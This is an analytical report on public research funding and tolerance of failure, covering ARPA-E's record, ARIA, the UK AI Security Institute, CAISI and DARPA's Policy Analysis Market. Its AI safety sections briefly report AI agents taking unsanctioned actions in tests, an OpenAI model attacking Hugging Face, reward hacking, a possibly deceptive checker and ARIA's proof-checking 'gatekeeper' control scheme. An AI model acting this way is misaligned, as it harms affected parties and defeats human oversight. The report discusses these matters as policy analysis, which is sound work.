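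The administration has made little use of this method so far. ARPA-E planned for 67 staff in FY2025 and 63 in FY2026, and the whole reduction was in people on loan from universities and other institutions, which is how it hires some program directors. The FY2027 request would keep the 63 positions and the $40 million for staff and administration, while cutting project money by 48 percent. Some of these planned positions could be vacant, but an administration trying to empty the agency would be unlikely to protect that budget. The agency also had a director, Conner Prochaska, in 2026.

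The rest of the department lost far more people. About 3,050 employees, nearly a fifth of its staff, left in 2025 through a scheme that encouraged resignations, according to Kizer and colleagues. Its science and energy innovation offices committed only about 2 percent of their available money that year. Staff losses may partly explain the low figure, although the department also had unusually large sums to spend from Biden-era laws and was reviewing existing awards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026) reported that new spending activity fell sharply again in the second quarter of 2026, even after Wright released nearly 2,000 paused awards.

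Slow spending of this kind is hard to challenge under the Impoundment Control Act. GAO does not treat delays caused by poor administration as a violation unless there is "concrete evidence of an intent to withhold" the money. In 2017 ARPA-E officials supplied that evidence when they told GAO about the department's order. If an agency has too few people to process its awards, there may be no such order.

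## Does ARPA-E's record justify tolerating failed projects?

ARPA-E's record partly justifies tolerating failed projects. Start-ups with ARPA-E awards later filed about twice as many patents as similar companies, and a few grantees have reached valuations above $1 billion. But nobody has measured how much cheaper or cleaner ARPA-E has made the country's energy, and its most quoted figures can't show what would have happened without it. The case for tolerating failure therefore also depends on economic theory and on evidence from medical research.

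### Why tolerance might produce better research

The 2017 National Academies committee cited *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) when it discussed how strict rules for ending projects can discourage exploration. The paper models the choice between a familiar method and a new one as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler knows the odds of one machine and can learn the odds of another only by playing it.

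Ending a grant after one failure can discourage a researcher from trying a better approach. Suppose a researcher has two rounds of work. The familiar method succeeds half the time, so using it twice gives one success on average. The new method has a 40 percent chance of working every time and a 60 percent chance of never working. A researcher who tries the new method first can repeat it if it works and return to the familiar one if it doesn't, which gives 1.1 successes on average (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5). The funder should therefore prefer that the researcher start with the new method. But the new method has a 60 percent chance of failing in the first round, compared with 50 percent for the familiar one, so a researcher who will lose the grant after one failure has a reason to avoid it. A bonus for first-round success would also discourage trying the new method.

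Manso concluded that the best incentive scheme tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-run success. It also needs job security, timely feedback and a commitment to a long-term plan. The long-run reward is essential because a researcher who does nothing will also fail early, so tolerating failure without it would reward idleness.

ARPA-E follows only some of this advice. Its quarterly reviews provide the feedback, but a three-year award that can end early is not a long-term commitment. The agency accepts a lot of risk when choosing projects but much less when managing them. Manso's model is about individuals, so it doesn't directly show how Congress should treat an agency. But an agency that could lose its budget after one bad year would be similarly tempted to avoid risky projects.

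The best-known test of these ideas comes from medical research. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The institute supports people for about five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. NIH usually pays for a specified project and is less forgiving at renewal. The economists chose NIH scientists who had won early-career prizes, and weighted the comparison so that the two groups had similar records beforehand.

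The Howard Hughes investigators published roughly 40 percent more papers, and nearly twice as many that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had about a third more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited earlier work. The economists took the extra flops as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, since they should have had fewer flops if the charity had merely picked better scientists. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because the investigators published more papers overall and flops made up about the same share of their work as before.

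The institute may also have spotted promise that earlier publications did not reveal, and it gives researchers generous funding as well as time. The study does not show that ARPA-E's method works, because that method is closer to NIH's funding of specified projects than to the freedom the institute gives researchers. It is better evidence for being patient with researchers than for choosing risky projects and stopping them quickly. It is even weaker evidence about political tolerance of failure, because few people notice a little-cited paper and the institute does not depend on a legislature for its money.

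### How many successes a funder needs

A research portfolio can be worth its cost even if most of its projects fail. In a hypothetical portfolio of 100 awards of $3 million each, where each success is worth $60 million to the public, five successes would cover the $300 million cost even if the other 95 awards produced nothing. A sixth would leave the public $60 million ahead.

Luck matters a good deal in such a portfolio. If every award has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the funder breaks even on average but still gets four or fewer successes about 44 percent of the time. A group of 25 awards would produce no successes 28 percent of the time. A critic who looked only at a group with no successes could reasonably call the programme a waste, but would be underestimating each award's chance of success.

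The conclusion also depends on valuing each success at $60 million. If each were worth $30 million, the funder would need ten successes. The value of a success at ARPA-E is unknown, so researchers have had to use patents, private investment and company valuations instead.

### What became of the first start-ups

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows the start-ups in the agency's first group of awards. Its data cover 1,287 US clean technology companies that were no more than five years old in 2010, including 25 that ARPA-E funded that year. It compares those 25 with start-ups that ARPA-E had turned down, start-ups funded by the Energy Department's renewable energy office, and the remaining companies.

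After their awards, 80 percent of the ARPA-E start-ups filed at least one successful patent application, a larger share than in any other group. But more than half of them had filed patents before ARPA-E chose them, so that figure alone is weak evidence of ARPA-E's effect. After adjusting for each company's age, technology, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, the researchers found that the ARPA-E start-ups still patented at about twice the rate of similar companies between 2011 and 2014, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Companies funded by the renewable energy office had no such advantage, which suggests that government money alone does not explain the difference.

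The commercial results were less impressive. The researchers did not detect a difference between the ARPA-E start-ups and similar companies in whether they had gone public or been acquired, whether they survived until 2019, or how much venture capital they raised from 2011 to 2017. However, 25 companies are too few to rule out a commercial effect. The estimate for venture capital was compatible with ARPA-E's companies raising anywhere from 30 percent less than similar ones to five times as much.

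Start-ups that ARPA-E had rejected raised roughly a tenth as much venture capital as comparable companies that had not applied, and they were less likely to survive. ARPA-E's awards may have rescued companies attempting something unusually difficult, or its program directors may simply have recognised the weaker applicants. Goldstein and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because ARPA-E does not choose its grantees at random.

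The list of rejected companies may also make ARPA-E's choices look better than they were. ARPA-E normally keeps unsuccessful applicants confidential, so the researchers relied on 100 projects that the agency had publicly "encouraged", about 18 percent of those it rejected. These applicants had agreed to publicity in the hope of making useful connections. A company that already had willing investors would have had less reason to agree, so the list may contain too many companies that were short of money.

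The patent result may be inflated, because ARPA-E likes to report patents and its program directors may have used their influence over grantees to encourage applications that other companies would not have bothered with. Norm Augustine, who chaired the National Academies committee that proposed the agency, said in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) that people in some places file four or five patents where one would do, while some large companies avoid patents so as not to reveal their research. Goldstein and colleagues found that the advantage held when they gave more weight to patents that later patents cited, which makes simple padding a less likely explanation, though a cited patent may still never lead to a product.

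ARPA-E's defenders objected that the study had missed some of the agency's best companies because it included only start-ups that existed when they received their awards, not those that grew out of university projects. One company it left out was QuantumScape, a battery company that came from a Stanford project and was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that her team needed companies that existed at the same time to compare "apples to apples". She was right about her method, but such a comparison will miss some of the largest successes of an agency that funds universities.

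David Danielson, one of ARPA-E's first program directors, proposed a different test, comparing the value of the agency's most successful companies with its total funding. Three companies that came out of ARPA-E projects were each worth at least $1 billion, and together they were worth $8.5 billion. The agency had received $3.3 billion up to then. He called this loosely equivalent to a 19 percent annual return for taxpayers. He was right to include the cost of failed projects. But taxpayers don't own the companies, and Danielson credited ARPA-E with all of their value, including whatever later investors had added. He was also working for an investment firm that had put money into ten ARPA-E start-ups.

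Danielson was more convincing on points that did not help the agency. He found more failures among the 25 start-ups than Goldstein's team did, and he said that a buyout is more often than not a sign of failure, because founders who give up usually find someone to take the technology cheaply. If he is right, counting acquisitions as successes makes any group of start-ups look healthier than it is.

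### What the National Academies found

The two National Academies reviews cover more of ARPA-E's projects, but the same difficulties apply. For the first, in 2017, Goldstein compared the agency's awards with those of two larger parts of the Energy Department, the Office of Science and the renewable energy office. She accounted for the size, length and date of each award and the type of recipient.

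| Office | Awards with at least one paper | Awards with at least one patent | Award money per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | 44% | 13% | $8.2 million |
| Office of Science | 27% | 2% | $18.1 million |
| Renewable energy office | 18% | 5% | $28.4 million |

The figures in the table are raw. After the adjustments, ARPA-E's projects were about as likely as the Office of Science's to lead to a publication, but they kept their lead in patents. This is the closest the evidence comes to comparing ARPA-E's way of funding with another, and it favours ARPA-E. The comparison is not fair, however, because the Office of Science funds basic research that may never lead to a patent, and the renewable energy office also funds work on technologies that companies already sell.

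The 2017 committee had also hoped to measure ARPA-E's social, economic and environmental effects but, according to the National Academies, decided there was not yet enough evidence because the agency had been running for only six years. As an example of how long such effects can take, it cited magnetic tape, which took more than 40 years to store information more cheaply than printed paper. The committee listed some useful results that are hard to count, such as showing that a line of research is a dead end.

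The second review came out in August 2026. Congress had allowed its committee to recommend closing ARPA-E (National Academies, 2026), but the committee called for reliable funding instead. The review's main comparison was between companies that had won awards and applicants that had not. Lowry reported that the winners had more patents and more follow-on funding in the years after the award.

The 2020 study also found that award winners outperformed rejected applicants. But when Goldstein and colleagues compared the winners with similar companies that had never applied, the financial advantage disappeared. Neither comparison is clearly the right one. Rejected applicants also wanted to do risky work but may be weaker companies, while companies that never applied may be as strong as the winners but attempting easier projects. A reader who sees only the comparison with rejected applicants will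 probably think too highly of ARPA-E.

Newspapers and lobbyists have mostly quoted the totals. Hiar reported that ARPA-E's projects had led to at least 173 companies, which had raised $15.2 billion from private investors. Prochaska had earlier credited the same sum to nearly 270 projects, which is probably more accurate because ARPA-E counts later investment by award. The AAU, which represents large research universities, had already used the count of 173 companies in a March fact sheet (AAU 2026), five months before the review. The totals therefore probably come from ARPA-E's own records, and the committee's endorsement does not make them independent.

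Private investors had put in about $3.60 for each dollar that ARPA-E had awarded. That ratio measures how much others have spent on these projects, not the return on public money, and some of those investors will lose what they put in. Natron Energy, which closed in 2025, counted as a success by this measure while it was raising money.

The value of the companies is a somewhat better guide. Prochaska reported that 36 companies had gone public, merged or found buyers at valuations totalling $22.3 billion. ARPA-E would have to be responsible for about 19 percent of that sum to match the $4.2 billion it has spent. But the valuations include money that investors put into the companies. If all of the $15.2 billion invested had gone to these 36, only $7.1 billion of the value would be new, and ARPA-E would have to be responsible for 59 percent of it. The share it needs lies between the two, because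 much of the investment went to other companies. An agency that provides early money and technical advice could plausibly deserve a fifth of the credit, but a claim to well over half would be hard to defend.

Those calculations count only what the companies were worth to their owners and leave out the wider benefits that are the main reason for public funding. The 2026 review reported that about 40 percent of ARPA-E's grants had a "crowding in" effect, which Grist described as other companies trying to copy a technology once a start-up has proved that it works. This lowers the original company's profits and raises the benefit to everyone else, so company valuations will understate ARPA-E's value wherever copying happens.

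Nobody has quantified that wider benefit. Augustine thought the ideal measure would be the tonnes of carbon that ARPA-E had kept out of the atmosphere, but said this was "probably impossible to figure". The 2026 committee asked the agency to get better at measuring its broader impacts, which suggests that good measurements did not yet exist.

### Did ARPA-E's successes need its help?

Sceptics can accept all of these figures and still object, as Broun's staff did in 2012, that follow-on funding for ARPA-E projects goes largely to companies that investors already liked. The National Academies' 2017 review gives this objection some support. Its committee looked at all 63 electricity storage projects that ARPA-E had funded by mid-2015, excluding the newest awards. Of these, 20 had attracted follow-on funding, and four companies had a mass-produced product on sale. Most of the companies with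 products had existed before their awards and had a clear technical plan. ARPA-E had typically paid them to demonstrate or improve something they already had, and the committee was not sure that the products on sale were the ones the agency had supported.

Two of the committee's success stories fit the same pattern. Smart Wires, which makes devices that control the flow of electricity on power lines, already had technology ready for field tests when it received its award. 1366 Technologies, which was developing a cheaper way to make silicon wafers for solar panels, was raising private money at the time of its award. In the 2020 study, 56 percent of the start-ups that ARPA-E chose already had venture capital, compared with 18 percent of those it rejected.

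One reply from ARPA-E's defenders is Majumdar's from 2012, that investors who back a company may still refuse to pay for its riskier ideas. Investment firms told GAO that they generally do not fund "unproven technologies", and one public company said that its management expected a return of at least 20 percent a year. 1366 Technologies used its award for basic research that led to a new process, which replaced the leading options its investors had paid for. Majumdar's reply fits that company well but fits Smart Wires less well, although Smart Wires said that ARPA-E's involvement had made it easier to raise money.

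The other reply is that a new concept takes seven to ten years to mature, as the 2017 committee noted, so only projects that started well advanced could have reached the market by 2017. The more original work was coming from universities, which produced all 20 of the new companies that Goldstein counted after ARPA-E awards. One was founded to sell a slippery coating that Harvard researchers had modelled on the pitcher plant.

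This second reply was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because the first awards are about 16 years old. ARPA-E could settle much of the argument by publishing how much of the $15.2 billion went to projects without private backing before their award. A large share would suggest that the agency had found ideas that investors had missed. If the share were small, the sceptics would have a good case that ARPA-E should choose differently, though not necessarily that it should tolerate fewer failures, since an agency that was picking safe companies would need to take more risk and more of its projects would then fail.

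### The odds of a scandal

A portfolio that pays for itself can still get its funder into trouble. Suppose each of the 100 hypothetical awards also has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming a scandal, through fraud, a spectacular bankruptcy or bad luck. The chance that none does is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the funder has about a 63 percent chance of at least one scandal, however well the rest of the portfolio does.

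Caution would not help the funder much. If it dropped its 20 riskiest awards, and these included two of the five successes, it would spend $240 million to produce $180 million of public benefit. The programme would lose money instead of breaking even, and would still have a 55 percent chance of a scandal.

The chance of a scandal has evidently been lower than 1 in 100 per ARPA-E project. At that rate, its 1,700 projects would have produced about 17 scandals, and none has become as notorious as Solyndra. By a standard statistical rule, the true chance could still be as high as about 0.18 percent per award, if one award's fate does not affect another's. For 100 awards, roughly what ARPA-E has made in an average year, the chance of at least one scandal would then be up to 16 percent. ARPA-E's awards are small, and few people outside the energy business follow them. A funder with larger awards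 or a more controversial subject should expect worse odds.

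## How could a public funder of AI safety research fail in public view?

A research project that finds nothing would probably attract little notice. An accident during testing, a compromising tie to an AI company or an abandoned programme would be harder to hide. The clearest case so far came in 2025, when the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) called off an £18 million competition at the centre of its AI safety programme because AI was improving faster than the agency had expected.

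### What the main funders pay for

Britain has two of the main public AI safety funders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful AI models and gives research grants. DSIT, the British science ministry, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, equal to half of what it had planned to spend over those last four years, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). These sums cover all of the institute's work, so only part of the money reaches outside researchers.

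Its largest grant scheme is the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project had £27 million from governments, charities and companies by February 2026. More than 800 teams applied and 60 won grants, which works out at about £450,000 per grant. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study the rules and incentives around AI systems, and LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to AISI's *Grants*, the institute has also selected 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems such as energy grids and financial markets, and set up a Challenge Fund with awards of up to £200,000.

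The Alignment Project may already have stalled. In February AISI promised to open a second round that summer. It later wrote on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants, and gave no reason for the change.

ARIA is the other British funder. Its founding law lets it favour research with a high risk of failure, and its programme directors have wide freedom, like ARPA-E's. Its yearly budget is due to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, according to CaSE, which campaigns for science funding. Most of that is not for AI safety. The agency has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. It has also set aside nearly £50 million for Scaling Trust, which looks for ways to let AI agents acting for different people deal with each other securely (Almeida, 2026, *UK's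 ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research*).

The nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which mainly tests models itself. It received $10 million in FY2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, and its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. The National Science Foundation, a large funder of American university research, launched a $100 million programme of regional AI hubs in August 2026. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes the programme's purpose as wider access to AI resources, which is not safety research. Canada's AI Safety Institute and the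 research organisation CIFAR are partners in the Alignment Project.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA started Safeguarded AI in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer. He planned to get useful work out of powerful AI systems without having to trust them. Engineers would write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid, and a specification of what is allowed to happen to it, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid and supply a "certificate", a mathematical object showing that the proposal met the specification. A small, trusted program would check the certificate and reject the proposal if the check failed. Checking a certificate is easy even when finding one is very hard, so the AI could do the difficult part.

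ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". It hoped that working examples would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind one.

The programme had three parts, covering software tools for writing the models and proofs, specialised AI systems to use those tools, and demonstrations in real industries. For the second part, ARIA offered £18 million to a single team, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). That was almost a third of the programme's funding.

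ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all beaten his expectations. He now thought that ordinary models would soon be able to do much of what the specialised ones were for, and that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team. When he mentioned this to the agency's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and the £18 million went to the software tools.

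In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of demonstrations in physical systems such as power grids. It let existing projects finish but shifted its focus to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove software or hardware secure. ARIA wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that it made the change because rapid progress had falsified its hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper is less useful if people can get the same dangerous abilities without passing through it. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, added in her revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

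ARIA was probably right to stop this project, and it did so before choosing a team, whereas ARPA-E ends failing projects after paying for part of the work. But an opponent could fairly say that taxpayers backed a plan for controlling advanced AI and got a cybersecurity programme within two years. Changing circumstances also undermined Solyndra, but by then the Energy Department had already lent it the money.

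### Research that yields nothing and methods that break

The Alignment Project's grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to say how many will fail. Most failures would be obscure, such as a theorem that nobody manages to prove. The sums are also small, and some funding terms limit the loss. The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears and requires reports on milestones. ARIA planned to decide after 12 months whether to continue a £14.2 million set of projects on its software tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

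A safety method that fails after people have come to rely on it would be much worse. One aim of ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects is to protect the code on millions of Android devices. Suppose a project proves a component secure, manufacturers install it, and hackers get in anyway. The proof could still be correct, because it covers only the properties in the specification, under the model's assumptions. Ammann acknowledged that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA could accurately explain this at a parliamentary hearing, but the explanation would not help it much.

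An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, gives some reason for optimism about the method. Software with this kind of proof withstood testers' attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort needed to prove software correct has grown steeply with its size, and ARIA is betting that AI will change that.

LawZero's grant has a similar risk. LawZero's design includes one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible. AISI has described the system as "safe-by-design", which would make the failure more embarrassing if another laboratory later showed that the checker could deceive its users.

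### Safety money that makes AI more capable

A public AI safety funder can also be accused of making the problem worse even when its research succeeds technically. Dalrymple said that AI companies could use ARIA's open-source tools to train their next models. A model trained to pass software tests may learn to pass them without solving the task, which is known as "reward hacking". This is harder with a proof checker, because the proof has to hold in every case. The tools are therefore useful for training, and Dalrymple called this a "win-win", since more capable models would make the tools more useful.

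One of the Alignment Project's grants has a similar double use. Researchers at Stanford are working on an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training, to make training results more predictable. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance.

Defenders can reply that models which write provably correct software would prevent many accidents, and that safety researchers need capable models for their own work. But a company can adopt the better training method and ignore the safety practice meant to accompany it. The objection is strongest where the company would have paid for the work itself, a criticism House Republicans made of some ARPA-E awards in 2012. Neither project has yet caused a scandal of this kind, but one might follow if a company credited a publicly funded tool for a model that later did serious damage.

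### Accidents during testing

Testers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, so some accidents are likely. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in its own tests.

The best-known accidents have happened at companies, and they have helped public funders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Obernolte told a House hearing that week that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Agence France-Presse, in The Straits Times) linked the extra British money to concern over incidents in testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's October budget also included £40 million for a unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

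A public funder should not count on the same sympathy if agents escaped from its own test. Legislators could no longer present the government as the solution, and would ask who approved the experiment.

A government tester can also fail by missing a serious problem in a model. If the model then causes harm, the company can point out that the government had examined it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

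### Money and staff from the companies

OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or 21 percent. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also partners. The UK institute tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, which help to pay for its grants. These ties are growing, as both companies have offered a new British laboratory on AI and biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The value of the credits depends on the companies' own prices. The government is putting in £100 million.

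These arrangements give safety researchers the access they need to the newest models, and company money pays for work that taxpayers would otherwise have to fund or do without. AISI has said that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and there is no evidence that OpenAI influenced the choice. But the suspicion of a link between a Democratic donor and Solyndra's loan did damage even though House Republicans never found one. A grant that produced findings favourable to OpenAI would invite the same suspicion, even if the research was sound.

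Hiring creates a similar problem, because much of the expertise is inside the companies that a funder is supposed to watch. The UK institute's staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI and before he could have favoured anyone. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason.

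### Programmes that politicians redirect

CAISI is also the main example of a public safety body that an administration has weakened without cutting its budget. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and officials said that dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, who succeeded Burns, resigned in July 2026 after three months.

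By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent head. According to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre had stopped publishing.

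The centre still has support in Congress, where the House science committee voted without dissent for Obernolte's bill to write it into law. But an agency that publishes nothing gives its supporters little to defend, and voters may assume its work has produced nothing.

### Why these failures are harder to explain than energy failures

ARPA-E can answer its critics with patents, private investment and company valuations, but a safety funder has no equivalent evidence. There is no market for fewer AI accidents, and AI companies might invest in a funded project because it made their models more capable. Safeguarded AI's move to cybersecurity partly solves this problem, since Ammann wants its applications to address problems worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The move also shows how the need for measurable results could draw money away from research on controlling advanced AI, where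 success is hard to measure.

Success in safety research may also look like nothing happening. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 5 percent a year, and a new safety method would halve that chance if it works. The chance of five years without an accident is 77 percent if the method is useless and 88 percent if it works. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that the method works should be only 53 percent confident after five years without an accident. If there is an accident in that time, their confidence should fall to about 34 percent. A fair-minded observer would therefore learn more from one accident than from five years without any. The negativity bias that Weaver described would make voters judge the method even more harshly.

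Political attention to AI makes this worse. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unlike ARPA-E's mistakes, an AI safety funder's would reach an audience that already has strong opinions about AI.

Those opinions also affect how people interpret a failure. When a method for controlling AI fails, the failure shows only that the method did not work under the conditions of the test. But people who believe that nobody can control advanced AI may take it as proof, and others may say that the danger was imaginary and the money wasted from the start. When a battery project fails, people don't conclude that batteries are impossible or that nobody needs electricity.

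Repeated failure would be more informative. If 60 quite different approaches all failed, that would be evidence that the problem is hard, and governments could use it when deciding which AI systems to allow. The companies that had helped pay for the research would not welcome that evidence.

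## What political backing would let such a funder accept visible failures?

A public AI safety funder would need budget rules that protect its money for several years, and politicians and users of its research who would defend it as soon as a failure reaches the news. The rules are easier to get, but they would not have saved a small DARPA project that the Pentagon dropped in 2003, less than a day after two senators attacked it. ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, has unusually strong legal protection but has not yet faced a comparable attack.

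### ARIA's law and its critics

The UK Parliament wrote tolerance of failure into ARIA's founding law. Section 3 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows the agency to "give particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". The bill's explanatory notes add that ARIA should get some value from its failures, for example if scientists pursuing an unworkable goal come across another promising technology. ARIA's staff can cite Section 3 to justify taking a risk, but it does not stop a minister or a newspaper from holding the result against them.

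Section 8 gives firmer protection. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by regulation until 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and both Houses of Parliament would then have to approve. Parliament could still close the agency sooner by passing a new law. ARIA's income is less secure, because the Act sets no minimum grant and lets ministers attach conditions, including repayment. A hostile government could keep ARIA open but give it almost nothing, much as ARPA-E existed without funding until 2009.

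So far the opposite has happened. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, championed ARIA and wanted it to have "extreme freedom" from Whitehall, according to Times Higher Education's *Amid funding discord*. A Labour government later raised its budget. ARIA has also outlasted its sponsoring department, DSIT, whose abolition the Commons Science and Technology Committee mentions in *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Ministers can refuse the chair's choice of chief executive only on national security grounds, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026), whereas a US president picks ARPA-E's director.

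ARIA's managers handle failing projects much as ARPA-E's do, with similar quarterly traffic-light ratings. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, told MPs in September 2025 that the agency celebrated red ratings because they showed it was learning. One programme director had decided within six months that two of his projects were not what they had seemed, and ARIA was closing them. Allison Gardner, the MP questioning Gur, said she completely supported this attitude (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

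MPs and peers have worried more about ARIA's climate research and its partnerships with American firms than about failure. Gardner asked about the backlash against ARIA's research on cooling the climate, and whether its ethics panel could stop a project. Gur said it could not, because a committee with a veto would push the agency towards the safest choices. The climate programme has a panel of outside experts who may voice concerns in public at any time without permission. In September 2026 peers pressed Gur's successor, Kathleen Fisher, about the American partnerships. She said that the benefits outweighed the risks, and that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility", as Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported. A minister had already told Parliament that more than 80 percent of ARIA's money goes to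 teams based in the UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026).

House Republicans similarly complained in 2012 about which companies ARPA-E had chosen, not about failed experiments. Legislators in both countries seem fairly relaxed about technical failure when the funder has warned them to expect it. But the evidence from ARIA is thin, because the agency finished its first small projects only in 2025 and none of its large programmes has publicly failed yet.

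ARIA seems warier of damage to its reputation than of failed research. In its annual report, it states a high appetite for risk in research results, a medium one for risk to its reputation, and a low one for risks involving safety, fraud and breaking the law. The first two can conflict when a project is scientifically promising but likely to offend people, as DARPA's was.

### The Policy Analysis Market

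In 2001 DARPA began funding research on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, the traders as a group put the chance of the event at about 30 percent. Such markets had already done well at forecasting elections and printer sales. According to Hanson, one of the project's economists, in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, DARPA wanted to know whether they could also forecast political and military events.

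Hanson's team planned a market in which traders would forecast economic growth, military activity and political stability in each of eight Middle Eastern countries, and how these would change if, say, American troops left Saudi Arabia. Bets would be limited to a few tens of dollars. The project had already had a technical failure, when a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over several days. The researchers replaced the trading mechanism and tested the new one in a laboratory.

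The public saw a sample screen on a website. The president of the company building the market had made it and included, as colourful examples, the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, showed the site to reporters. Wyden called the project "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", and both senators warned that terrorists could bet on their own attacks. Wyden said the project had cost $600,000 so far and would cost about $150,000 more, although the administration had requested $8 million more for the wider programme (transcript in *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003)).

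The next morning John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told a hearing that the Pentagon had agreed to drop the project (Mark, 2003, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*). Carl Levin, a Democrat, said he had first thought the project was a hoax (CNN Money, 2003, *Pentagon folds bets on terror*). Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told senators that he shared their shock, though he praised the office behind the project as "brilliantly imaginative" (Sun Journal). Dorgan wanted the people who had thought of it off the public payroll. The head of the office, John Poindexter, soon resigned, and two months later the Pentagon lost all of that office's research.

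Hanson calls the senators' main charge false and complains that nobody in Congress checked it with the researchers before the project ended. He is hardly neutral, but an outside assessment partly supports him. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, found that assassinations were not on the official list of likely contracts and thought the limits on bets made it very unlikely that terrorists could earn much. But the senators' examples were on the project's own site, and the plan did allow contracts on specific events.

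The project also faced a serious scientific objection. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly singled out the contractor that had made the faulty part, but after the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, the wrong company's shares fell most. Looney took this as a reason not to rely too heavily on markets for intelligence. A public debate about this evidence might still have ended the project, but for better reasons.

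DARPA survived, but its reputation did not save the project. Several things made the project easy to abandon. The Senate had already voted to cut off Poindexter's office over Total Information Awareness, a plan to search databases holding information on millions of Americans. The project also had no customer inside government. Hanson's team had considered running markets within agencies but chose a public one, partly because no single agency was keen to take part. DARPA was also slow to explain itself. Wyden said he had written to ask for details and got no reply, and Hanson recalls that DARPA said nothing on the day of the news conference.

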